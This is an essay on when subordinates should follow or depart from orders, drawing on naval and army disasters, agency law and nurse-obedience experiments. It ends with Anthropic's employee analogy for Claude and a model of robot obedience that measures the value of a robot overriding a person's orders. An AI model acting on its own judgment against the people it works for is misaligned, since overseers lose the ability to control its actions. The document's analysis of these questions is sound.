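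The Admiralty in London worried about the opposite precedent, that any officer who caused a disaster by blindly following orders might cite the verdict in his defence. It also concluded that Markham's belief that *Victoria* would circle round him was "not warranted by the proper interpretation of the signal". According to Hansard's *The Loss of the Victoria*, the minister gave no answer when the member of parliament Gibson Bowles asked whether the words "preserving the order of the Fleet" didn't prove Markham right. The Admiralty faulted Markham and Johnstone for acting too slowly to prevent the collision but, as The Spectator was pleased to report, did not support the idea that they should have disobeyed.

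Markham finished his posting and then spent years on half pay without a command. According to Williams, he did not get another until 1901, after his wife wrote to a royal friend on his behalf.

Two surviving officers said they had heard Tryon take the blame on *Victoria*'s bridge, which is the best evidence that he had made a mistake. Some writers have suggested instead that he was setting Markham a problem, and expected *Camperdown* to find a way round *Victoria* without instructions. Tryon was fond of tests like that. He had devised a system of manoeuvres, known as TA, in which captains followed the flagship's movements without detailed signals and had to use their initiative. On either theory, he would have been glad if Markham had acted differently.

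The historian Andrew Gordon blames the navy's culture. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* summarises his argument that decades of peace had accustomed officers to instant obedience, and that at least three of them saw the danger but failed to act as "circuit breakers". Pascoe, in *The founding of the Naval Review and its raison d'etre*, largely accepts the broader picture of an inflexible navy, but reports the historian Matthew Seligmann's objection that much of the evidence comes from reformers who had an interest in making the old navy look rigid. Seligmann is writing about the years just before 1914, though, and Bourke's evidence seems to show some of what Gordon describes.

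### Copenhagen: an order or a permission?

The same navy revered Horatio Nelson for ignoring a signal. On 2 April 1801 Nelson led part of a British fleet against a line of Danish warships and floating batteries off Copenhagen. His commander, Sir Hyde Parker, was several miles away with the rest. Parker could see that three of Nelson's twelve battleships were aground, but smoke hid much of the fighting. After about three hours he hoisted the signal to discontinue the action.

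The wording of that signal was plain, but its intent is disputed. Parker's chaplain later said the two admirals had agreed beforehand that a recall would leave Nelson free to choose. In Robert Southey's 1813 biography of Nelson, Parker explains that Nelson would ignore the signal if he could win, and could use it as an excuse if he had to retreat. But Parker sent the signal to every ship, and the other captains had no way of knowing whether it was a permission or an order. An army officer standing beside Nelson recalled that he was angry and said he would be damned if he stopped fighting, which does not sound like the reaction of a man who had agreed to such an arrangement.

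Nelson acknowledged the signal and kept his own signal for close action flying. In the famous version, he put a telescope to his blind eye and said he really did not see the recall. Some historians doubt that he used the telescope.

Unlike Parker, Nelson could see how the Danish ships were holding up and knew that withdrawing would take his damaged ships through a difficult channel past a fort that was still in action. When he did leave, under a truce, his flagship ran aground. He couldn't easily have consulted Parker, because a boat would have taken far too long and signal flags couldn't convey this kind of explanation.

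Captain Edward Riou, whose frigates were close to the fort, saw the recall and obeyed it. He is said to have wondered aloud what Nelson would think of them. A Danish shot killed him as his ship turned away. If the signal was meant only to give Nelson permission to withdraw, nobody had intended to order Riou to retreat.

Nobody put Nelson on trial, and within weeks the government recalled Parker and gave Nelson the fleet. If the chaplain was right about the arrangement, and Nelson had forgotten it or never understood it, then his famous act of disobedience was not disobedience, even though he meant to disobey. He would be like Greenawalt's player, who means to disobey her coach but departs only from the coach's words, because the ban wasn't meant to cover easy shots.

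### Balaclava: which guns?

At Balaclava, in the Crimea, on 25 October 1854, Lord Raglan, the British commander, had a better view of the battle than his cavalry below. He was watching from high ground above two valleys. Russian troops had captured several British guns on the ridge between the valleys, and he thought he saw them preparing to take the guns away. He sent Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, an order to advance rapidly to the front, follow the enemy, and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". The order ended with the word "Immediate".

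Lucan could not see the captured guns. The only guns that seemed to be in front of him were a Russian battery at the far end of the northern valley, with more artillery on both sides of the approach. He questioned the messenger, Captain Louis Nolan, who had just seen the field from Raglan's position. By Lucan's account, Nolan flung out an arm and told him his enemy and his guns were there. Lucan ordered Lord Cardigan's Light Brigade down the valley. When Cardigan pointed out the batteries, Lucan replied that Raglan insisted on it. Roughly 670 men charged, and about 110 died.

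Raglan's immediate intent is fairly clear, because an earlier order, which Lucan also had, told the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights. The new order contained another clue, since it concerned guns being carried away, and a battery drawn up to fire was not being moved. But Raglan had written "the guns" as though there were only one set, which must have seemed obvious from his position.

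Lucan did ask Nolan what the order meant, but the answer misled him. He could have sent a rider back up to Raglan or someone onto the ridge to look, but either would have taken time, and the order made him think he had none. Historians still argue over which way Nolan pointed and whether he had understood the order himself. Early in the charge Nolan rode across the front of the brigade, perhaps to turn it towards the ridge, and a shell killed him before anyone could find out why.

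Raglan blamed Lucan and told him that a lieutenant-general ought to have used his discretion. The government recalled Lucan and refused his request for a court-martial, though he eventually became a field marshal.

When The Spectator defended Markham's obedience in 1893, it cited the Charge of the Light Brigade as a disaster caused by strict discipline that had nonetheless inspired the whole army. The troopers were disciplined, but Lucan was not strictly following Raglan's order, because he sent them down the valley towards the wrong guns. Neither firmer obedience nor a greater willingness to disobey would have helped him, since he had misunderstood the order. He needed a better description of the target, or a messenger who noticed that he could not see it.

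### The *Goeben*: superior to whom?

On 30 July 1914, just before Britain entered the First World War, the Admiralty telegraphed instructions to Admiral Sir Berkeley Milne, who commanded in the Mediterranean. Winston Churchill, the navy's political head, had drafted them. Milne was to help protect French troopships, if possible by engaging fast German ships such as the battle cruiser *Goeben*. At this stage, he was not to be drawn into battle with "superior forces", except alongside the French in a general battle. Churchill later wrote that the "superior forces" he had in mind were the Austrian battle fleet.

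Milne had three battle cruisers, which together were much stronger than *Goeben*. The telegram had also named *Goeben* as a target, so the word "superior" in its warning to him could hardly include her. Milne passed the warning on to Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge, who had four older armoured cruisers. Compared with those ships, *Goeben* could count as "superior".

On the night of 6 August, Troubridge was steaming to intercept *Goeben* off Greece. He at first meant to fight, preferably before full daylight. Then his flag captain, Fawcet Wray, argued that in daylight and open water *Goeben* could stay out of the cruisers' range and sink them one by one. Troubridge decided *Goeben* was a superior force and turned away. She reached the Dardanelles, and her arrival helped bring the Ottoman Empire into the war on Germany's side.

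The original telegram contained a hint that Churchill had meant slower ships, because it added that Milne's squadrons were fast enough to choose their moment. They could not do this against *Goeben*, which was faster than Troubridge's cruisers. But the warning was clearly meant to avoid throwing ships away early in the war, and that purpose seemed to apply to four cruisers facing a battle cruiser in daylight.

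Troubridge had wireless, so he could have asked that night. He told his court-martial that he had raised the point with Milne a few days earlier, saying he considered a battle cruiser superior to his squadron unless he could get within range. Milne had answered that the question would not arise, because Troubridge would have two battle cruisers with him. Milne then took those ships elsewhere. If this account is right, Troubridge asked the right question in good time, but Milne's answer no longer applied once the battle cruisers were gone.

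The court acquitted him in November 1914. It accepted that his instructions justified treating *Goeben* as a superior force, but the Admiralty never gave him another command at sea. Historians disagree about whether the cruisers would have lost. Four ships attacking from different directions might have damaged *Goeben* enough to slow her until Milne arrived.

Other officers were following Troubridge's case, including Rear-Admiral Christopher Cradock, who was hunting a stronger German squadron off South America that autumn. He reportedly wrote that he would take care not to suffer Troubridge's fate. He attacked on 1 November, four days before Troubridge's trial began, and died along with about 1,600 men. His orders were unclear too, and historians still disagree about what the Admiralty expected of him.

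### The collisions that didn't happen

After the *Victoria* verdict, two senior officers, Lord Charles Beresford and Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby, wrote to the *United Service Gazette* about what would have happened if Markham had refused to turn. They wrote that *Victoria* might have survived, but Markham would have faced a court-martial and received no sympathy, because nobody would have realised he had prevented a catastrophe. They concluded that unconditional obedience was the only workable principle.

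Their conclusion doesn't follow, but they had noticed that when a subordinate prevents a disaster by departing from an order, there is often nothing to see afterwards. Tracey's refusal in 1890 would probably be forgotten if the same manoeuvre had not sunk a battleship three years later. In 1908 two cruisers in the fleet commanded by Admiral Beresford, *Good Hope* and *Argyll*, received orders that might have made them collide, and Rear-Admiral Percy Scott avoided the danger by taking a different course.

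Successful obedience is just as easy to overlook. Noel's evidence suggests that captains had carried out many of Tryon's puzzling signals without harm. To find out whether captains did better by obeying such signals or by departing from them, a historian would need to count every case, including the uneventful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that captains obey 100 puzzling signals and 2 end in disaster, and that they depart from another 20 and 5 end in disaster. Departing would be over twelve times as dangerous. But a historian who collected only famous cases might find the two disasters caused by obedience and one brilliant departure, and conclude that officers should trust their own judgment more.

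The numbers could just as easily be the reverse. The Spectator had no count either when it predicted that private judgment would cause a hundred catastrophes for every one it prevented. Four cases can show that some kinds of failure are possible, such as a messenger making an order less clear or a warning changing its meaning when someone passes it on, but they can't show how common those failures are.

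Knowing the result also changes how the evidence looks. If *Victoria* had passed safely outside *Camperdown*, "preserving the order of the fleet" would seem an obvious hint, and Markham would seem perceptive for taking it. Whether a subordinate deserves praise or blame for a result he couldn't foresee is a separate moral question. But even someone who wants to ignore the result has to reconstruct what the officer believed beforehand, and much of the evidence comes from men who were defending their careers. Markham, Lucan and Troubridge all explained themselves after they knew what had happened, and by then Tryon and Nolan, who could have contradicted Markham and Lucan, were dead.

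## What do employers and the law expect of an agent whose instructions no longer fit?

When instructions go wrong in trade, the dispute usually ends in a claim for money rather than a court-martial, and the law of agency has fairly detailed rules for settling it. In agency law, an *agent* is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under her control. A housekeeper who buys meat on his employer's account is an agent, and so is a bank that pays its customer's bills.

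DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, calls an agent an extension of the principal rather than a substitute who decides what is best for her. An agent therefore needs a principal who can control him. When California's elected officials declined to defend the state's ban on same-sex marriage in court, the campaigners behind the ban sought to do so. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that they were not the state's agents, partly because they "answer to no one". Caring about the ban's purpose didn't give them authority to act for California.

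### What the principal wants now

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out US agency law in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, whose drafting DeMott led. American courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints, an agent has authority to do what the principal has told him to do, expressly or by implication, and anything "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives. His authority depends on how he reasonably understands her instructions and objectives "when the agent determines how to act".

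The agent has to consider what the principal wants now, which may differ from what she wanted when she gave the instruction. Suppose a stable owner tells her groom in March to order hay for ten horses every week, and in June she sells four of them. If the groom goes on ordering for ten, he is following her words, but he can't reasonably think she still wants that much hay, so he has no authority to buy it. DeMott likewise describes the agent's duty as interpreting instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. Courts disagreed about whether legislators who tied jury service to the vote wanted judges to take account of later changes, but the Restatement's default is that agents should.

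If an agent knows what the principal means by a word, her meaning governs, even when it differs from the ordinary one. A housekeeper who knows that his employer calls any soup meat "beef" may buy chicken when she asks for beef. But if he knows she meant something narrower than the dictionary definition, he can't rely on the dictionary. What a reasonable person in his position would think she meant, given the circumstances he knows about and his duty of loyalty to her, matters only if he doesn't know her meaning.

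The agent's view of the principal's objectives also has to fit what she has told him and the circumstances in which she took him on. In Open Casebook's example, someone who has agreed to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account but not a games console. Under the same test, the housekeeper cannot justify spending the soup money on a circus by saying that his employer ultimately wants happy children.

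An agent can exceed his authority even while doing exactly what his instructions describe. In one of the Restatement's examples, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands that this is all she may do. One cheque has a term printed on the back under which anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Although her instructions cover endorsing cheques, she knows they don't cover giving up the photographer's claims, so she has no authority to do that by signing.

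### Unclear orders and clear ones in English law

The leading English case on ambiguous instructions is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius asking them to ship him 500 tons of sugar at or below a maximum price. He added that fifty tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons at that price, and they sent it. Livingston refused the sugar, saying he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The House of Lords held that he couldn't reject it, because his letter could also be read as a request to buy whatever they could up to about that amount, and the agents had honestly acted on that reading.

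The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) restates the principle that an agent does not breach his contract by acting on an honest and reasonable interpretation of an instruction, even if the principal meant something else. This seems fair, because the principal chose the words. Lord Lucan would have had at least an argument under this rule, since "the guns" could have meant either of two sets and he had asked the messenger which ones Raglan meant.

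The agent's reading has to be reasonable, though, and sometimes it is unreasonable to act on any reading without checking first. The Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge, Robert Goff, who said in 1983 that if the ambiguity is obvious on the face of a document, the agent may well have to get it cleared up before acting, "if time permits". He thought modern communications strengthened this point. Livingston's agents, who relied on letters sent by sea, could hardly have consulted him without risking the purchase.

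Judges can disagree about how doubtful an instruction must be before an agent should check with his principal. In a case from the 1920s, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that, given the mismatch, the bank should have asked whether he had made a mistake. The House of Lords accepted that the bank had to take care over such instructions, but found that it had taken enough care.

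The instruction in *Philipp* itself was clear. In 2018 a fraudster posing as an official investigator convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they needed to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and told the bank to send a total of £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Each time, the bank telephoned her to check and made the payment after she confirmed. She later argued that the bank should have refused because it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

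Her instruction matched her immediate intent but defeated her purpose of keeping the money safe. The Supreme Court held that the bank had been right to carry it out. A bank's duty of care applies when an instruction is unclear or leaves the bank some choice about how to act. When the instruction is clear, leaves no such choice, and really comes from the customer, the bank must pay promptly and need not consider whether the payment is wise.

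Asking is usually the best way to resolve doubt, but here it didn't help. The bank confirmed by phone that Mrs Philipp wanted the payments made, but she wanted them because she had been lied to. To help her, someone had to persuade her of that, and a police officer had already tried and failed when he visited the couple to warn them days before the first payment.

A bank is an unusually constrained agent, so the Court's decision about one is weak evidence that English law follows the principal's words while American law follows her purpose. A bank handles enormous numbers of payments and ordinarily owes its customer a debt rather than a trustee's loyalty. The Court also stressed that a bank and its customer could agree on different terms. A housekeeper in charge of someone's home for months has agreed to much looser terms, and I doubt that an English court would make him buy hay for horses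 his employer had sold.

The Supreme Court also discussed a New Zealand case in which Westpac refused to make a payment because it believed it would be helping someone commit a breach of trust. The belief may have been reasonable, but there was no evidence of any wrongdoing, and the bank lost. So an agent who reasonably misreads an unclear instruction has a defence, but a bank that reasonably but wrongly refuses a clear one does not. The difference makes sense because Livingston's agents were trying to carry out his choice, while Westpac replaced its customer's choice with its own.

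### "Buy no more horses"

*The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014) works out what follows from seeing an agent as the principal's extension. To test the rules, suppose the owner of a menagerie with ten horses tells its manager, "Buy no more horses," and gives no reason.

One of the horses dies. "No more horses" could mean that the manager must not buy another horse, or that he must not have more than ten. The owner may never have noticed the ambiguity, because both readings required the same thing while all ten horses were healthy. If the manager knows that she was worried about space in the stables, he can reasonably think that she would accept a replacement. He can't assume this if she had been complaining about the price of horses or talking about giving up the riding act. If he knows nothing about her reasons, both readings are open and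 he should ask her. Goff's remark was about ambiguity that is visible on the face of a document, but the case for asking seems just as good when the ambiguity only appears later. If he can't reach her and a performance tomorrow needs ten horses, he has a fair argument for buying a replacement and a better argument for hiring one.

Now suppose that all ten are alive, and a dealer offers the manager a superb horse at half its value, for today only. The manager has no authority to buy it, even if he feels that his owner would never have given the instruction had she known. Her words cover this purchase, and a low price is weak evidence that she would make an exception. Anyone who tells a manager to stop buying horses can expect that someone will offer him a good one, and she may have given the order because he couldn't resist a bargain. It would be different if she had told him that horses were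 too expensive this year and that he should wait for prices to fall, because then she would have been waiting for a bargain like this.

The manager may also think the instruction foolish. He has run menageries for thirty years and is sure that the public comes for the horses. If nothing has changed since the owner gave the instruction, he merely disagrees with it and has nothing to interpret. He can tell her so, and he can resign if he feels strongly enough. But the more he knows about horses, the more he needs to remember that she was entitled to decide how many to keep. As Shapiro argues about plans generally, he can't give himself more discretion just because he thinks she underestimated him.

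In the last variation the manager follows the instruction exactly and buys no horses. But when the dealer turns up with the bargain, the manager sends him to a rival menagerie owned by a friend. This wrongs his employer, since under the Restatement an agent may not help his principal's competitors in matters that fall within his work for her. DeMott's 2015 chapter explains that obeying the instruction is no defence, because a principal's right to loyalty doesn't depend on whether the agent has performed his other duties.

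The owner could have allowed the manager to help her rival. But according to DeMott, a principal's consent to disloyal conduct must concern a specific act, or a type of act she could reasonably expect, and the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect her judgment. The manager can infer from "Buy no more horses" that the owner doesn't want this horse, but not that she is happy for her competitor to have it.

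English law reaches a similar result by reading a condition into every grant of authority. Sir Harold Reckitt, who was going abroad, gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques, and told the bank that the power applied "without restriction". Terrington used one of the cheques to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The words literally allowed this, but as the Supreme Court says in *Philipp*, it goes without saying that an agent has authority only to act honestly in his principal's interests. Sir Harold did not need to rule out such purchases expressly.

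These duties protect only people who have an agent. DeMott describes a lawsuit by customers of Priceline, a travel website that invited them to name a price for a hotel room. If Priceline could get a room for less, it booked the room and kept the difference without telling them. The customers argued that Priceline was their agent and owed them the difference. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because the customers didn't have the control over Priceline that a principal has over an agent.

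### The duty to pass on what the agent knows

Under the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that he knows she would want, or that matter to his work for her, as long as he can do so without breaching a duty to someone else. A manager who has no authority to buy the bargain horse may therefore still have to tell his principal about it. She can waive this duty by telling him not to bother her about horses. Otherwise it applies whether or not he thinks the facts would change her mind.

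This duty removes much of the pressure to choose between obeying and correcting an order. Crassus's engineer could have written back to recommend the smaller mast, and sent the larger one if Crassus insisted or there was no time to wait for an answer. Passing on a fact also helps when the principal has a reason she hasn't shared, because she can turn down the bargain horse without explaining why.

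### When the boss is also an agent

Most employees take orders from a manager rather than an owner, and the manager is also an agent of the firm. The Restatement calls the two superior and subordinate coagents, and requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. Ordinarily, then, a subordinate should treat the manager's order as the firm's. If a company owns the menagerie and its manager tells a buyer to stop buying horses because he wrongly thinks crowds prefer camels, the buyer should stop. The company chose the manager to make that judgment and accepted that he would sometimes get it wrong.

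But the manager's personal wishes don't have the standing of an owner's. An owner can ban horses because she dislikes the smell, since the money is hers, but a manager who does the same is using someone else's money. The buyer's loyalty is to the company, so he should interpret an order by looking for a purpose the company could have. If the manager can't be asked, or his answer makes no sense, the buyer can ask someone above the manager without betraying anyone.

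An agent may have to refuse an order that appears dishonest. In a 1988 case, the chairman of a company called Quincecare told a bank to pay out money the company had borrowed to buy four chemist's shops, then stole the money. The judge held that a bank must not carry out such an order while it has reasonable grounds to believe the order is an attempt to steal from the company, but he found that this bank had no such grounds. In a later case, a bank had to compensate a company called Singularis because it had paid out on the orders of the company's chairman and sole shareholder despite obvious signs of fraud.

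Mrs Philipp relied on these cases, but the Supreme Court answered that she had given the order herself. A dishonest chairman has no authority to rob his company, so his order isn't really the company's, and a bank with good reason to suspect him should find out what the company wants. Mrs Philipp was the customer, so the bank had no one else to consult.

The threshold is quite high. In another case the Court reviewed, the trial judge accepted that "mere suspicion or unease" was not enough and that a bank need not act as an amateur detective. That seems right for an employee too. A buyer who refused every order that might suit his manager's private interests would soon be making the manager's decisions himself. But if he learns that the manager has been sending horse dealers to his brother's circus, he has grounds for more than unease, and he should tell the company before he follows the order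 any further.

AI developers have borrowed the comparison with an employee. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to treat a business that deploys it roughly like a relatively trusted manager or employer. Claude should generally follow a restrictive or unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. Anthropic has used the example of an airline that tells its chatbot not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays, and would tell customers that he can't discuss the weather.

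Legal scholars are examining how far the comparison holds, among them DeMott herself in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) thinks agency law is good at identifying problems such as discretion and loyalty, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic, and argue that ordinary software design can address several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law can discipline a human agent. A program with no access to the menagerie's bank account can't buy a horse, however it reads its instructions. Such a limit also prevents justified departures from the instructions, such as replacing a horse that has died.

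### Approval after the fact

Suppose the manager buys the bargain horse anyway, and the owner is delighted. She can *ratify* the purchase, which means approving it afterwards so that it has the same legal effect as if she had authorised it beforehand. She doesn't have to say so, because knowing what happened and keeping the horse is usually enough.

An employer's silence can be taken as agreement to a contract its agent has made. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper manufacturer had instructed its Sydney agents in writing to submit all contracts to it for approval. The agents made a contract to supply paper, and the customers later sued the manufacturer for breaking it. The manufacturer said it had never approved the contract. The High Court of Australia, applying *Ireland v Livingston*, held that the instructions could reasonably be read as allowing the agents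 to make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the manufacturer objected. If the customers had relied on that reading and the manufacturer had failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed.

There was also evidence that the manufacturer had behaved this way before. Some months earlier, the same agents had signed a three-year contract to supply a Brisbane newspaper company, and the customers offered to show that the manufacturer had simply started sending the paper. If a principal keeps accepting what her agent does without comment, he has some reason to think that she reads her own instructions loosely, but only if she knows what he is doing. A manager who hides the horse in a distant field for six months can't treat his principal's silence as approval.

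The owner's approval settles who owns the horse and who has to pay for it, but it is much weaker evidence that the manager was right to buy it. She may be pleased only because the horse turned out well. If it had gone lame in a week, she might fairly have reminded him of what she had said. Or she may keep a horse she never wanted because the dealer won't take it back and selling it elsewhere would cost her more. Under the Restatement, when a principal ratifies a transaction only to avoid a loss like this, the agent can't use the ratification as a defence against her.

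## How well do subordinates infer what a superior wants?

An agent has to act on what he reasonably believes his principal wants now, and mission command puts officers in much the same position in battle. Both depend on people judging fairly well what a superior wants. Lawrence Shattuck, an American army officer who taught behavioural sciences at West Point, tested this in four army battalions and published the results in *Military Review* in 2000. His study is usually quoted as finding that subordinates' decisions matched what their commander wanted only 34% of the time.

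### Four battalions and two surprises

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of his intent, for four company commanders. They then had a week to write orders for their own units and brief them back to him, so they had much more information than the word "guns" in a hurried note would have given them.

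Shattuck then changed the situation in two ways. In one report, something blocked the companies from completing their task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the other, they had finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander explained what he expected each company commander to do, each company commander explained what he would do, and the battalion commander compared the answers.

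Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53%, matched their own. Shattuck discounted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 of 32, or 34%.

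The figure is correct but narrow, because it counts only cases where a subordinate reached the expected decision for the right reasons. Excluding lucky guesses makes sense in a test of understanding, since luck won't last, but it is harder to justify excluding the three plans that the commander saw and approved. Including them raises the score to 14 of 32, or 44%.

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, raises a related objection in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). Shattuck seems to have asked the battalion commanders whether a decision matched the one they expected, rather than whether it fell within their intent. Some of the 15 decisions they rejected might have passed that easier test. If so, more than 53% of the decisions were acceptable.

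The sample was also small. Even if all 32 decisions had been independent, a result of 34% would be compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 52%. They weren't independent, because each officer made two of them and four officers shared each commander.

The study also doesn't show that the officers should have followed their orders to the letter. In one report they couldn't carry out the task, and in the other they had already done it, so the literal orders gave no further guidance. Some officers went wrong because they stuck to their assigned mission after something important had happened nearby. Another decided to move his company when there was no time, which would have exposed its flank to the attacking enemy. Superiors and subordinates sometimes disagreed about what a technical term such as "delay" meant.

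The successful officers first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before moving. Most of the unsuccessful officers didn't mention the intent. The officers had worked for their commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longest did not clearly do better. That is surprising, but with only sixteen officers, Shattuck could easily have missed a modest benefit.

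### What commanders leave out

Subordinates may also guess badly because commanders tell them the wrong things. *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (Stewart, 2009) compares three studies of what statements of intent contain. In the American study, Gary Klein and his colleagues analyzed 35 statements that officers had written during field exercises. Only eight gave the higher-level goals that the mission was supposed to serve. More than a third of the content described the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere and which is little help to a company commander once it has failed.

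Klein suspected that the exercises were partly to blame, because no higher headquarters took part. The other two studies surveyed 76 Australian and 103 British officers and other personnel, who ranked the mission's purpose third and fourth in importance among the things a statement should contain. These surveys collected opinions, while Klein examined real statements, so British and Australian officers might leave out the purpose just as often when they have an order to finish.

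Stewart uses the comparison to distinguish two ideas of what intent is for. A commander may have a particular solution in mind and want his subordinates to find it, or he may be setting limits within which any solution will do. Shattuck's scoring fits the first idea better. A subordinate's chance of being judged right therefore depends partly on how many answers his superior would accept. The superior can raise that chance by accepting more answers, even if his subordinates get no better at inferring what he wants.

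None of the other seven studies in Stewart's chapter for Stouffer and Farley repeated Shattuck's experiment, so his 34% still comes only from those four battalions. The closest to a second estimate is from a multinational headquarters exercise in which staff marked short statements about their commander's intent as true or false. Philip Farrell, one of the researchers, found that they were right about 70% of the time. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the gap between 70% and 34% overstates how much better these staff did. If they either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it only about 40% of the time.

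Andrew Leggatt, who analysed the same exercise, found that staff in the non-English-speaking countries did worse than the others but were just as confident. The teams that worked most closely with the commander did best, mainly because they were better at recognising what he did *not* want. Commanders seldom write down what they don't want, and only five of Klein's 35 statements mentioned an outcome to avoid.

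Agreement among colleagues can also mislead people. In an Australian army experiment, Peter Murphy asked a brigade commander's subordinates to rank four possible responses to an event. On one occasion, three of them largely agreed with each other and disagreed with their commander. Officers with the same training who read the same order may make the same mistake, so a colleague's agreement is weaker evidence of what the commander wants than it seems.

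### Twenty milligrams of Astroten

Shattuck told his officers that the situation had changed. Outside an experiment, a subordinate has to notice for himself that an order doesn't fit, and then be willing to act. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a study of nurses that is relevant to both.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, then told her to give 20 mg to a patient. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. The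 pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stepped in before any nurse could give them.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to comply. Of 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital who were given a description of the situation, 31 said they would refuse. The groups differed, since most of the second group were students and none had an impatient doctor on the line, but the contrast is still a good reason to doubt people who say they would certainly have questioned an order.

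About half of the nurses who complied said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the dose was too high, so they never wondered what the doctor wanted. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Like Markham, who believed Tryon must have a plan, they inferred a reason they couldn't see, and here the inference was a poor one. They had never spoken to Dr Smith before, so they knew of no earlier orders from him that had seemed puzzling but turned out to be sound.

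The nurses also had two superiors, which is easy to miss if all this is called "obedience". The hospital had told them not to take orders by telephone, so they broke its rule by obeying the doctor. They explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and were annoyed when a nurse refused. They may have been right about what the hospital really expected on an ordinary night, but it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted them to give a double dose on a stranger's order.

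In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call on 18 nurses, but only two prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues.

JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss the order with others. That probably helped, but the experiment can't show it, because Rank and Jacobson changed all three things together. The familiar drug seems at least as important. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient can see that the order is dangerous, while a nurse given the unfamiliar Astroten has only the label to weigh against the doctor's order. Knowing the doctor is the least likely explanation, since people would normally be more willing to obey a doctor they know, though a known doctor is also easier to call back.

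A later simulation suggests that having colleagues in the room is not enough to stop teams from following a wrong order. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician entered and gave an incorrect order. According to Simply Psychology, exactly half the teams followed it, and they were more likely to do so when team members failed to challenge one another and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. In Rank and Jacobson's study, by contrast, the doctor gave his order by telephone, so nurses could discuss it without him hearing.

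On real wards, whether nurses check an order seems to depend on whether they have time. The nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* usually double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, partly because they feared legal trouble. On busy wards they sometimes relied on routine instead. Urgent orders are therefore likely to get the least scrutiny, although Dr Smith's urgency was one of the few suspicious things about him that a nurse could hear.

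### A robot that doesn't always do what it is told

These studies show people guessing badly and failing to question orders they should have questioned, but not how good a subordinate's guesses must be before acting on them works better than following orders literally. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled that choice mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* The subordinate in their model is a robot, which they define as any autonomous system.

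In each round, a person orders the robot to take some action. She knows what she wants. The robot doesn't, but it tries to get her as much of it as possible and can learn from her orders so far. She is more likely to order actions that are better for her, but she sometimes orders the wrong one, and a number called β sets how often. When β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, her orders are practically random.

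Milli and colleagues define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it does what she ordered:

*O* = P(*a* = *o*)

Here *o* is the action she ordered and *a* is the action the robot takes. The score measures literal obedience, so a robot that notices a mistake in her order and does what she meant to ask for gets a lower score, though in Greenawalt's terms it has departed only from her words.

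They then define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra value she gets because the robot makes its own choice:

Δ = E[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*o*)]

*R* is how much an action is worth to her. It depends on the action's features, such as what it costs and how long it takes, and on how much weight she gives to each. The robot can see the features but has to estimate the weights from her past orders.

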